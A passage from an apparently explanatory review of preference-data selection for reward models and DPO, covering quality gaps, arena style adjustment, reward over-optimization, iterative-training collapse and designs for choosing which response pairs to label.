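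Pukdee and colleagues advise developers to use a larger N when labels are scarce, but they count picking the best of N as one label. In the UltraFeedback test, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Finding the best of 16 through pairwise comparisons takes 15 of them, so the smaller dataset would need 30,720 comparisons and the larger one 8,192. They put the number of comparisons at log₂ N, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The smaller dataset also needs twice as many generated responses. The advice holds if judges can pick the best of 16 with less effort than four pairwise comparisons, which is plausible for images but not for long answers.

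### Pools shaped for different uses

Raising N widens all the margins, but changing the pool of responses can widen the ones that matter for a particular use. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by making responses in one band of the quality range more or less common. They used bands of 30 percentiles, set N to 4, and trained each reward model on 512 pairs.

On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset of harmful and harmless answers, adding low-scoring responses gave the best accuracy, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. The important comparisons in this dataset are between harmful and acceptable answers, and mediocre responses fall between the two.

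For mathematics, the test paired a correct solution to a school problem with the most convincing wrong one. Adding high-scoring responses hurt again, but thinning out the middle of the pool helped, even though the researchers had recommended pools with many near-correct solutions. This pool was already strong. Most of its responses scored around 25, close to the correct solutions in the test, while the wrong solutions averaged about 15, so the middle of the pool did not lie between right and wrong answers.

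For general requests, a model has to distinguish among a broad range of decent answers. On UltraFeedback, concentrating responses in the quality bands from the lower middle to the top reduced accuracy, and putting fewer there improved it. The score distributions of the best and worst pools differed only slightly in shape, so this result supports the theory less strongly than the safety result does.

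### Contrast and comparisons across prompts

A simpler way to look for informative pairs is to choose responses that differ a lot in content. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured this using the cosine similarity between the two responses' embeddings. They trained reward models either on pairs with a similarity below 0.8, which they called "high information", or on an equal number of random pairs. The low-similarity pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with 1 billion or more. Results also varied across the four datasets.

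These findings are weak evidence about the quality gap, because two answers can differ in wording but be equally good. They do suggest that the best contrast depends on the model being trained. A small model may need obvious differences, while a larger one can also learn from subtle ones.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) propose widening the quality gap by comparing responses to different prompts. They assume that judges order two responses correctly more often when the gap is wide. If the scores of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a Bradley–Terry judge gets 67.5% of random pairs right. If the variance is ten times larger, it gets 84% right.

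Average quality also varies from prompt to prompt, so responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt. If the averages also have a standard deviation of 1, cross-prompt pairs raise the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt pairs never reduce label accuracy on average if each prompt's scores have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and widening the quality gap helps judges less and less as the gap grows.

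Cross-prompt pairs could also show that the answers to one prompt are better overall than the answers to another, which ordinary pairs can't. But the judge's task is harder to define. Someone comparing a poem with a tax calculation may be judging which request was easier to fulfill or more interesting, whereas the theorem assumes that judges can compare the answers on a common scale.

The same paper recommends pairs fairly close in reward when the aim is to learn the size of the gap. A wide gap makes it easy to learn which response is better, but hard to measure by how much. An error of one percentage point in the estimated win rate changes the estimated score gap by 0.04 at an even split, but by nearly 0.6 when the better response wins 98% of the time.

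### Good pairs against wide gaps

The studies so far trained reward models or analyzed labels. Other experiments train the language model itself with DPO, then measure its performance on benchmarks. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already learned to follow instructions. They collected responses from 17 open models, including the one being trained. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 9, and they used the scores to pair responses.

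Training on pairs with a quality gap of 2 or 3 points worked best. Averaged over six benchmarks, it beat training on pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.29 points and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.42. On ArenaHard, a test with difficult user requests, pairs with a gap of 1 were only 0.2 points behind, while those with a gap of 4 or more were 11.8 behind.

The quality level had a larger effect. He and colleagues compared pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 with pairs where it scored 6 or less, keeping the distribution of gaps the same. The high-scoring pairs led by 9.35 points. When the team later added its improvements one at a time on 14,000 pairs, moderate gaps added 0.45 points and higher scores added another 1.36.

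He and colleagues also tested quality spread. They had five models answer each prompt and calculated the variance of the scores. Training on prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less produced better models than training on higher-variance prompts. The researchers attribute this to the finer distinctions that such responses require. Variance is also low when every model scores 8 or 9, so higher response quality may explain part of the gain.

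*What Matters in Data for DPO?* uses the same starting model but separates the quality gap from the quality level more cleanly. The researchers scored responses with a reward model, then built datasets that varied either the gap or the level while keeping the other nearly or exactly constant. They measured performance by win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for length.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Win rate before and after |
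|---|---|---|
| Better preferred responses | Gap of about 3.5 | 24.3%, 33.0% |
| Better preferred responses | Gap of about 1.4 | 21.3%, 28.4% |
| Gap widened from 1.9 to 3.5 | Identical preferred responses | 31.6%, 33.0% |
| Gap widened from 1.3 to 4.5 | Identical preferred responses | 28.4%, 29.2% |

In the top two rows, the rejected responses also had to improve to keep the gap constant, so the gains of 7 to 9 points reflect the quality of both responses. Another test improved only the preferred responses and kept the rejected ones at the lowest of five quality grades, which raised the win rate on UltraFeedback from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best responses still as the preferred ones, replacing the worst rejected responses with good ones lowered the win rate only to 33.6%.

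According to the paper, this is because DPO learns from how much more common good responses are among preferred responses than among rejected ones. Once the rejected responses clearly differ from the good ones, making them even worse hardly changes this. If the rejected responses come from the model being trained, DPO behaves almost like supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. In a comparison on UltraFeedback, the two methods reached 37.6% and 35.8%.

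### How weak responses can teach a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, cited earlier for the finding that a 3-billion-parameter model can supply useful preferred responses for an 8-billion-parameter one, seems to contradict this. In one experiment, the researchers removed all UltraFeedback responses from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining preferred responses lowered the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses, each paired with a worse one, raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

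A proof for a simple classification problem shows how this can happen. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. A student at 37° is right 80% of the time, while two teachers at 60° and 73° are right 67% and 60% of the time. Training pushes the student toward the better teacher's answers and away from the worse teacher's, so the student moves along the difference between the two teachers' directions. This difference points partly toward the correct direction because the better teacher is closer to it.

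The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors. If α₀, α_c and α_r are the cosines of the angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher, training helps when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e$$

where *e* measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. In the example, the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so *e* must be below 0.09. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and *e* is usually close to zero. The student still has to stop in time, because long training would also teach it the teachers' errors.

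To measure the effect of the gap, the researchers paired seven sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in all 21 combinations and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The benefit of training grew with the gap between the two models' average ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Improving the preferred responses helped only until the model that wrote them was about as capable as the model being trained.

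Two combinations made the trained model worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model, and the rejected ones came from either the 32- or the 14-billion-parameter model. During training, the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell. The researchers suspect that this drop does the most harm when both responses are much better than what the model can write, because training then discourages good behavior.

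### What each study held fixed

All three DPO projects trained the same Tülu 3 model in their main experiments, so the starting model can't explain their different conclusions. The conclusions differ partly because the projects use "gap" to mean different things. He and colleagues selected individual pairs by their gap on a scale from 0 to 9. The 0.55-point gap in the Qwen experiment is the difference between two models' average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and the individual pairs include wide gaps, narrow ones and some where the smaller model gave the better answer.

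The studies also differ in what they allowed to vary with the gap. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* kept the preferred responses identical and found that widening the gap helped slightly. He and colleagues describe balancing their gap groups by size. In a pair with a gap of 4 or more, the rejected response scores at most 5, and the preferred response can score as low as 4. The poor result for wide gaps may therefore come partly from the low quality of the responses.

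The disagreement over quality level is smaller than it looks. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also found a smaller gain than the quality gap alone would predict when the preferred responses came from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, far weaker than the model being trained. Preferred responses that score 6 or less, or come from the lowest quality grades, may also be worse than what the trained model already produces. The remaining disagreement is over whether raising quality above the trained model's own level helps. On that question, the Qwen comparison paired each source of preferred responses with the rejected responses that worked best with it, so the quality gap varied, whereas the other two projects controlled it.

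The measured effect also depends on the benchmark. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, better pairs with a wide gap raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 8.7 points but the school mathematics score by only 0.7. An average over many tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as the one in the Qwen experiment, could hide most of an improvement in chat. The choice of benchmark can't be the whole explanation, because training on the best weak pairs also gave slightly better results on AlpacaEval 2 than training on the established Tülu 3 dataset.

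The source of the responses can matter more than either their quality gap or their quality level. He and colleagues got their best results by pairing one on-policy response with one off-policy response and allowing either to be preferred. This averaged 29.4 across three benchmarks, compared with 23.4 when the on-policy response was always preferred and 15.9 when it was always rejected. When the labels always favor one source, a model can fit them by learning to recognize its own style, regardless of the answers' quality.

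### Different measures of the same gap

The measured gap in a pair also depends on the scorer. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the pairs in five open DPO datasets with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, its scores matched the recorded preference for only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for pairs of computer programs, where mistakes are easier to see. Some of the mismatches must come from wrong labels and some from the reward model's own biases, so a developer who removes every mismatched pair also removes some correctly recorded preferences.

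Developers can also measure the gap with a language model's implicit reward, the log-ratio that DPO uses as a score. *Less is More* (2025) found that this implicit gap correlates only weakly with the gap measured by an external reward model. It recommends giving low priority to any pair with a small gap on either measure. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead favors pairs with a large external gap and a small implicit gap, because the model being trained has not yet learned those preferences.

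The two rules treat the implicit gap differently because it comes from different models. *Less is More* calculates it with small models trained on a sample of the preferences, so it provides a second check on the label. Huang and colleagues calculate it with the current model, so it shows what that model has already learned. By their measure, the most useful gap changes during training, and a pair that teaches a lot at the start may teach almost nothing later.

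### Better scores or a truer picture of preferences?

Most of these experiments test whether a model improves on benchmarks or whether a reward model ranks responses correctly. Neither result shows that the data reveal how much judges value each attribute. The difference is clearest in another experiment from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which used the number of sections with bold headings as a stand-in for quality.

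The 3-billion-parameter Llama model produced 5.9 such sections per response before training. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three sections beat two raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Going beyond the examples is welcome when the attribute is mathematical skill, but a judge who prefers three sections to two probably doesn't want 81. The pairs show only the direction of the preference between two and three sections, and training extended it far outside the range that anyone compared.

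A reward model can likewise rank responses well and still misjudge the strength of preferences. Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random and found that accuracy held up fairly well until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, while the predicted win rates moved toward 50%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, flipping 30% of labels turns a 92% win rate into 67%, which keeps the responses in the same order but shrinks the score gap from 2.4 to 0.7.

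Selecting pairs by their overall gap also changes how attributes correlate. Suppose a judge weights accuracy and formatting equally, and the differences on the two are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Among pairs whose total gap is greater than 2, the two differences have a correlation of +0.57, because a gap that wide usually requires both to favor the same response. Among pairs with a total gap below 1, the correlation is −0.73. Pairs with wide gaps therefore have clear labels but make it hard to tell which attribute the judge rewarded. More of the narrow-gap pairs trade one attribute off against the other, which would help answer that question, but their labels are noisier.

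## What decides between responses that are all good?

As models improve, developers get more pairs of responses that are close in quality, and the labels for these pairs are noisy. A strong model seldom gives an obviously bad answer, and neither do its closest rivals, so comparing its responses with each other or with theirs raises the quality level but shrinks the quality spread. When Meta developed *Llama 2* (2023), judges marked a growing share of pairs "negligibly better" or "unsure" as the model improved over successive rounds of labeling.

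### Closer responses, less agreement

Meta's judges also recorded how much better the preferred response was. The company's helpfulness reward model matched their choice on 81% of pairs rated "significantly better", 68% of those rated "better", 61% of those rated "slightly better" and 55% of the rest. Judges agreed with one another more often on the clearer pairs too. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had already found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They blamed a shortage of excellent responses in the training data, so they collected new comparisons of their latest models' responses and retrained.

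*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) adds more recent evidence that points the same way. Its 87 participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) wrote both answers in a pair, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. The researchers chose pairs that differed substantially, yet only 291 of the 821 usable judgments expressed a clear preference. Ten participants judged some pairs again three days later. They picked the same response in 74% of the pairs where they had first called it much better, and in 59% of those where they had called it slightly better. The margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 22 points either way because only 75 comparisons were repeated, so the result is mainly useful as support for Meta's.

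Automated judges did badly even on the clear preferences. A language model judge matched people's choices 59.6% of the time, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%. A small model trained on other participants' choices, using features such as whether the personal facts were relevant, matched 72.8%, about as often as people repeated their own clear preferences. So the choices followed a pattern that the automated judges did not capture.

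In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria that a language model checks one by one. The rubrics picked the better of two responses in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% from a stronger one. The second figure is below 50% because the researchers counted ties as errors, and two strong responses can easily meet the same criteria.

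Lower agreement between judges doesn't prove that the quality gap has shrunk. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the score gap by a noise level that depends on the prompt, so a vague request could lower agreement as much as two nearly equal answers would. Asking judges how strongly they feel helps somewhat, but *ResponseRank* (2025) found that agreement between judges indicated the strength of a preference better than their stated strength did.

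### How arenas adjust for style

If judges can barely separate the best models on substance, length and formatting may affect their ranking. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment for this on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site that later became LMArena and then Arena. It adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

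Here *s* is a model's strength, *z*ₖ is the difference between the two answers on style feature *k*, and γₖ is that feature's coefficient. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values before standardizing it, so 40 tokens (words or word fragments) against 20 counts as a much larger difference than 520 against 500. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) repeated the analysis with tone and emoji added.

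| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, with length | 2025, with length, tone and emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Very positive tone | | | 0.029 |

Length matters far more than anything else. When two models are equally strong, the one whose response is longer by one standard deviation wins 56% of the time instead of 50%. That advantage is worth 43 points on the arena's scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, compared with 5 points for lists. Most of the apparent advantage of lists disappears once the analysis includes length, probably because long answers contain more lists.

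Other arenas make similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena in which people occasionally compare two answers during an ordinary conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The table shows how the adjustments changed some models' ranks.

| Arena | Model | Rank before | Rank after |
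|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |

The adjusted ranks are not necessarily closer to the models' true quality. LMSYS points out that explaining the reasoning behind an answer makes it longer and may also make it better. Scale AI's adjustment includes loading time, because slower answers won more often. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but says that other, unmeasured differences could explain the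 result. If the extra reasoning does improve the answers, the adjustment removes a real advantage in quality.

Arena still adjusts some of its rankings for style, and it publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the adjustment. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena also started correcting some votes for two other biases. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models did better when the earlier answers in a conversation came from the same company's models. Its ranking of agents, launched in June 2026, uses votes along with signs such as file downloads and repeated attempts.

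Surge AI, which sells human-labeled data and so has a commercial interest, accuses voters of rewarding confidence over accuracy. In its example, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area. Style control removes the average advantage of a long or well-formatted answer, but it doesn't identify the votes that rewarded a mistake.

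Developers can also choose models to suit the voters. Software blogger Willison quotes a study that identified 27 private variants Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and notes that bulleted lists and answers of certain lengths tend to do well. LMArena disputed some of the study's other figures, such as the share of open models on the site, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Since September 2025, it has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until the models collect enough new votes after release. New votes correct for luck in the earlier scores, but a variant whose style voters like keeps its advantage.

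### Does style decide more among strong models?

Style can become more decisive among strong models even if its weight never changes, as the arithmetic for two attributes showed. The length coefficient hardly changed between August 2024 and April 2025, and LMArena (2025) described its style coefficients as fairly stable in data up to July 2025. A length advantage worth 43 points makes the weaker model the favorite only if the two models are less than 43 points apart. Against a rival 200 points stronger, it raises the chance of winning only from 24% to 29%. In Scale AI's adjusted ranking, 53 points separated the first model from the seventh.

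This is an inference from two separate arenas. A direct test would estimate the style coefficients separately for closely matched and badly matched pairs of models, then compare how much of the variation in verdicts style explains in each group.

The prompts also affect how close strong models appear. In November 2025 Arena introduced a category for the most expert 5.5% of its prompts, and found that these prompts separated models more sharply than its broader category of hard prompts. When Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts, but the two differed little on easier ones, which were much more common. Harder prompts can therefore restore some of the quality spread without adding weaker models.

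### Three explanations for the advantage of style

When a longer or better-formatted answer wins, the judge may have seen that both answers were equally good and picked the more pleasant one. The judge may instead have missed a difference in substance. Or the winning answer may have been better in ways the analysis did not measure, which would make style seem to matter more than it did.

Some evidence suggests that judges miss differences in substance. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Scoring accuracy and other qualities separately improved the judgments of language models, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers. This suggests that the crowd workers often failed to notice the factual errors. If they had noticed them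 but given them too little weight, a separate accuracy score should have helped. The study is only indirect evidence about pairs of strong responses, because some of the answers it compared had factual errors.

Scale AI's result for easy prompts could mean that the responses are tied, because extra reasoning may add nothing to an answer that is already good enough. It could also mean that judges can't see the improvement. LMSYS's example of longer explanations supports the third possibility, but nobody measured how often such explanations make the answer better.

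An experiment could separate these explanations. Experts would find pairs of strong answers in which one has slightly better content, and editors would write a plain and an elaborate version of each answer without changing the content. Judges would compare the versions with and without the experts' notes on how the content differs.

| Explanation | Same content, different style | Better content in plain style, no notes | Better content in plain style, with notes |
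|---|---|---|---|
| Style breaks ties | Elaborate version wins | Better content wins | Better content wins |
| Judges miss differences in substance | Elaborate version wins | Elaborate version wins | Better content wins |
| Style stands in for quality | About even | Better content wins | Better content wins |

If judges still preferred the elaborate version when they had the notes, they would value its style more than the difference in content. The result could vary with the subject, because a voter can check a joke unaided but may need help with a diagnosis.

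### Why errors among the best responses matter

Mistakes in ranking two good responses matter more when developers train a model against the reward. Training multiplies each response's original probability by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is its reward and a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. Suppose the starting model's responses have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. After training, the highest-reward tenth make up 63% of the model's output, and the lowest-reward tenth make up less than 0.01%.

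In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues derive the trained model's expected win rate against the starting model when some of the rewards are wrong. The table applies their formula to a reward that ranks either the worst half or the best half of responses in reverse order.

| β | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
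| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Reversing the best half does more damage as training gets stronger. The win rate rises and then falls, a pattern called reward over-optimization. Reversing the worst half soon makes almost no difference.

The Llama 2 paper argues instead that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the model. Both views can be right. In the calculation, even when the ranking within the worst half is reversed, its responses still score below every good response. But if the reward model gave some terrible responses the highest scores, strong training would make them common. Comparisons among the best responses therefore can't replace comparisons that teach a reward model to recognize bad ones.

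Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better examples improve the reward. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric from each prompt alone, then revised it after seeing two responses and identifying what distinguished them. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For diverse pairs, the researchers drew 16 responses per prompt from several excellent models and repeatedly compared the two with the highest scores. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model against each rubric, and GPT-4.1 compared the results with a stronger version of the same model.

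| Examples used to revise the rubric | General prompts | Medical prompts | Finance prompts | Rubric accuracy on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

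In one medical case, two great responses tied under the original rubric, which missed an important difference between them. Only one said that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, and adding a criterion for this to the rubric broke the tie.

Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the trained models, some of the gain may reflect its own biases. HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from experts, is a partial check. The score on it was 0.300 with the original rubric, 0.291 with one good pair, 0.316 with one great pair, and 0.351 with four diverse great pairs. The experiment did not include four good pairs, so only the single-pair results compare great pairs with good ones.

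The benefit may also depend on using rubrics. Adding 5,000 responses from other models to the training data of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model did not make it any better at guiding training. The researchers suspect that such a model learns superficial features of the stronger models' writing, but they acknowledge that other teams have succeeded with far more data.

### When a model supplies its own next pool

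Developers can get more good responses by sampling from the latest trained model, but each round of training changes the pool of responses compared in the next. Chen and colleagues, whose work on the order learned by identity preference optimization (IPO) appeared earlier, also studied this loop.

When good responses make up more of the pool, IPO can learn wider gaps between them. So if one round of training makes poor responses rarer, the next round may favor the best response even more strongly.

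Chen and colleagues prove that shifting the pool toward higher-ranked responses always widens the learned gaps between good responses in a common situation, where a few good responses compete with each other and all clearly beat a long tail of poor ones. The good responses must also differ enough from each other. With 10 good responses out of 10,000, and every poor one at least 5 points below all the good ones, a gap of about 0.06 between any two good responses is enough.

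For repeated training, the update from round *t* to the next is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\exp\!\Big(\frac{W_t(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here π_*t* is the current model, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and *W*ₜ is a response's average win rate against the current pool. The constant α sets how strongly training is anchored to the current model instead of the reference model. A share λ of the pool comes from the current model, and the rest from a fixed source.

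Suppose there are only two responses, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time in every round, and β is 0.1. If the model starts with equal probabilities, one round of training makes it write A 73% of the time. With α = 0, it stays there however often developers repeat the training. With α = 0.5, it settles at 88%, and with α = 0.9, at 99.995%. With α = 1, every round adds to the previous one until the model writes only A.

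Chen and colleagues prove that this collapse onto a single response happens whenever α = 1 and the preferences meet a slightly stricter version of strong transitivity, the condition under which the pool can't change the order. If α is below 1, the fixed reference model prevents complete collapse, but the trained model can still come arbitrarily close to it as α approaches 1 or β approaches 0. Using a more diverse reference model or fixed source doesn't remove this tendency.

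Cyclic preferences can make the model oscillate instead. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.5 + *a*, an even mix of the three is unstable when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

With 60% win rates, β = 0.1 and a pool drawn entirely from the current model, the model keeps cycling if α is above about 0.82. If half the pool comes from the fixed source, that limit rises to 0.96. Chen and colleagues also give a conservative condition that guarantees a stable outcome for any preferences. In this example, it requires α to be below 0.13 for the first pool and below 0.57 for the second. They reach the same qualitative conclusions for DPO.

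Their experiments simulated these updates with ratings from the HelpSteer dataset, without retraining a language model. For each pair among four responses, they picked one rated attribute at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win rate. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive sets and 118 cyclic ones. On average, anchoring more to the current model or using more on-policy responses increased concentration in the first group and oscillations in the second. Because the researchers created the cycles by switching attributes between pairs, these counts do not measure how common cycles are in human preferences. The simulations also use exact win rates and a fixed list of responses, whereas a real model can write new and better ones.

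Concentration also makes the evidence harder to correct. If the model writes A 99.995% of the time, only about one in 11,000 random pairs of its own responses compares A with B. Later rounds of labeling would provide almost no information about the 40% of verdicts that favored B, or about whether judges had since changed their minds.

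## How can one choose pairs and check what the choice did?

The best pairs to label depend on what the labels are for. To estimate one attribute's weight, an analyst needs pairs that differ clearly on that attribute and little on anything else. To rank responses, the analyst needs pairs whose order is still in doubt. A developer training a model needs pairs that distinguish between the responses that model is likely to write. Describing what people value is hardest, because every relevant attribute has to vary and people may disagree about each one. In an example from *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a user with average tastes prefers a response with a table to an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the version without the table.

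### Pairs that separate two attributes

Suppose a judge gives accuracy and formatting a weight of 1 per point each. In 98% of random pairs, the same response leads by one point on both attributes. The other 2% are trade-offs, where one response leads by a point on accuracy and the other by a point on formatting. The label on a common pair depends only on the sum of the two weights, and the label on a trade-off pair depends only on their difference, so an analyst needs both kinds of pair to work out either weight.

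The information matrix expresses this for any number of attributes:

$$M = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, g_i g_i^{\top}$$

Here *g*ᵢ lists the first response's lead on each attribute in pair *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the chance that that response wins. The inverse of *M* gives the variances of the estimated weights. If the same response leads by equal amounts on both attributes in every pair, *M* has no inverse and no number of labels can separate the weights. The table shows the standard errors from 1,000 labels.

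| Share of trade-off pairs | Error in each weight | Error in the sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (random pairs) | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Random pairs need nearly eight times as many labels to estimate each weight as well as an even split does. But random pairs are better for someone who only wants to rank responses whose accuracy and formatting rise and fall together, because that ranking depends on the sum of the two weights.

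A large pool of responses gives an analyst enough pairs to choose from. With 1,000 prompts and two responses each, an analyst would find about 20 trade-off pairs. Twelve responses per prompt give 66,000 possible pairs, including about 1,320 trade-offs, so the analyst could label 500 trade-off pairs and 500 other pairs. Someone has to measure both attributes before labeling starts, which is easy for formatting but hard for accuracy.

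### Choosing pairs to train a model

Han and colleagues derive a similar criterion for DPO. The starting model writes a pool of responses for each prompt, and the developer decides how often to label each possible pair before seeing any labels. They measure the result by average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With *n* labels, the trained model's shortfall from the best possible result is at most a constant times

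$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big), \qquad \Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_D\big[g g^{\top}\big]$$

In this formula, *g* measures how the score gap within a pair changes with each model parameter, and Σ_D† is a generalized inverse of the average of *gg*ᵀ over the chosen pairs. The matrix *I* measures how strongly each parameter affects what the model writes, so errors that hardly change its responses get little weight. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, averaged over a range of possible true preferences, so no method that learns from the same pairs can improve on DPO by more than a constant factor.

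Suppose the model's own responses vary in the same way as the random pairs in the example above. The criterion is 1.00 for random pairs, 1.00 for an even split and 0.64 for the best mix, in which 12.5% of pairs are trade-offs. A developer training this model should seek out trade-offs, but fewer than an analyst who wants the individual weights would. Unlike *M*, Σ_D leaves out the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which the proof absorbs into constants. The criterion can therefore favor pairs that differ a lot even when their verdicts are nearly certain.

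The best design depends on the preferences that the labels are meant to reveal. Han and colleagues use the starting model's parameters instead, and prove that this works nearly as well if the ideal model is close to the starting one. In simulations, using these parameters worked almost as well as using the true values. In one with 200 prompts and 16 responses each, their design reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with Dope, an earlier design method, and by 58–61% compared with a version of ActiveDPO that picks all its pairs in one batch. A rule that favored the starting model's most probable responses did poorly.

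Two experiments used real language models. In the first, GPT-2-large wrote movie reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The researchers either picked 175 prompts from 1,000 that had two responses each, or took 175 prompts with eight responses each and picked one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. With either method, the trained model earned more reward at a given distance from the starting model than it did when trained on arbitrary pairs.

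In the second, they selected 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 existing pairs in HH-RLHF and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on them. GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones, and training on the selected pairs gave higher win rates than the benchmark at both sizes and all three sampling temperatures. This result is weaker support for generating a larger pool, because the responses were already paired. The benchmark used the first pairs in the pool instead of a random sample, so part of the advantage could come from the order of the data.

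The features in both experiments came from the model's internal representation of each response. A design based on them spreads labels over directions that are important in that representation, which may not correspond to named attributes such as accuracy or warmth. An analyst who wants to estimate the weights of named attributes has to include those attributes in *g*.

### Choosing pairs as labels arrive

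In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) instead aim to learn the correct order for every pair in a collection. Their simpler method keeps a confidence interval for each pair's score gap and labels the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. It would therefore label a pair with an interval from −0.2 to 0.3, whose order is still unknown, before a pair with a wider interval from 1 to 5, whose order is already settled.

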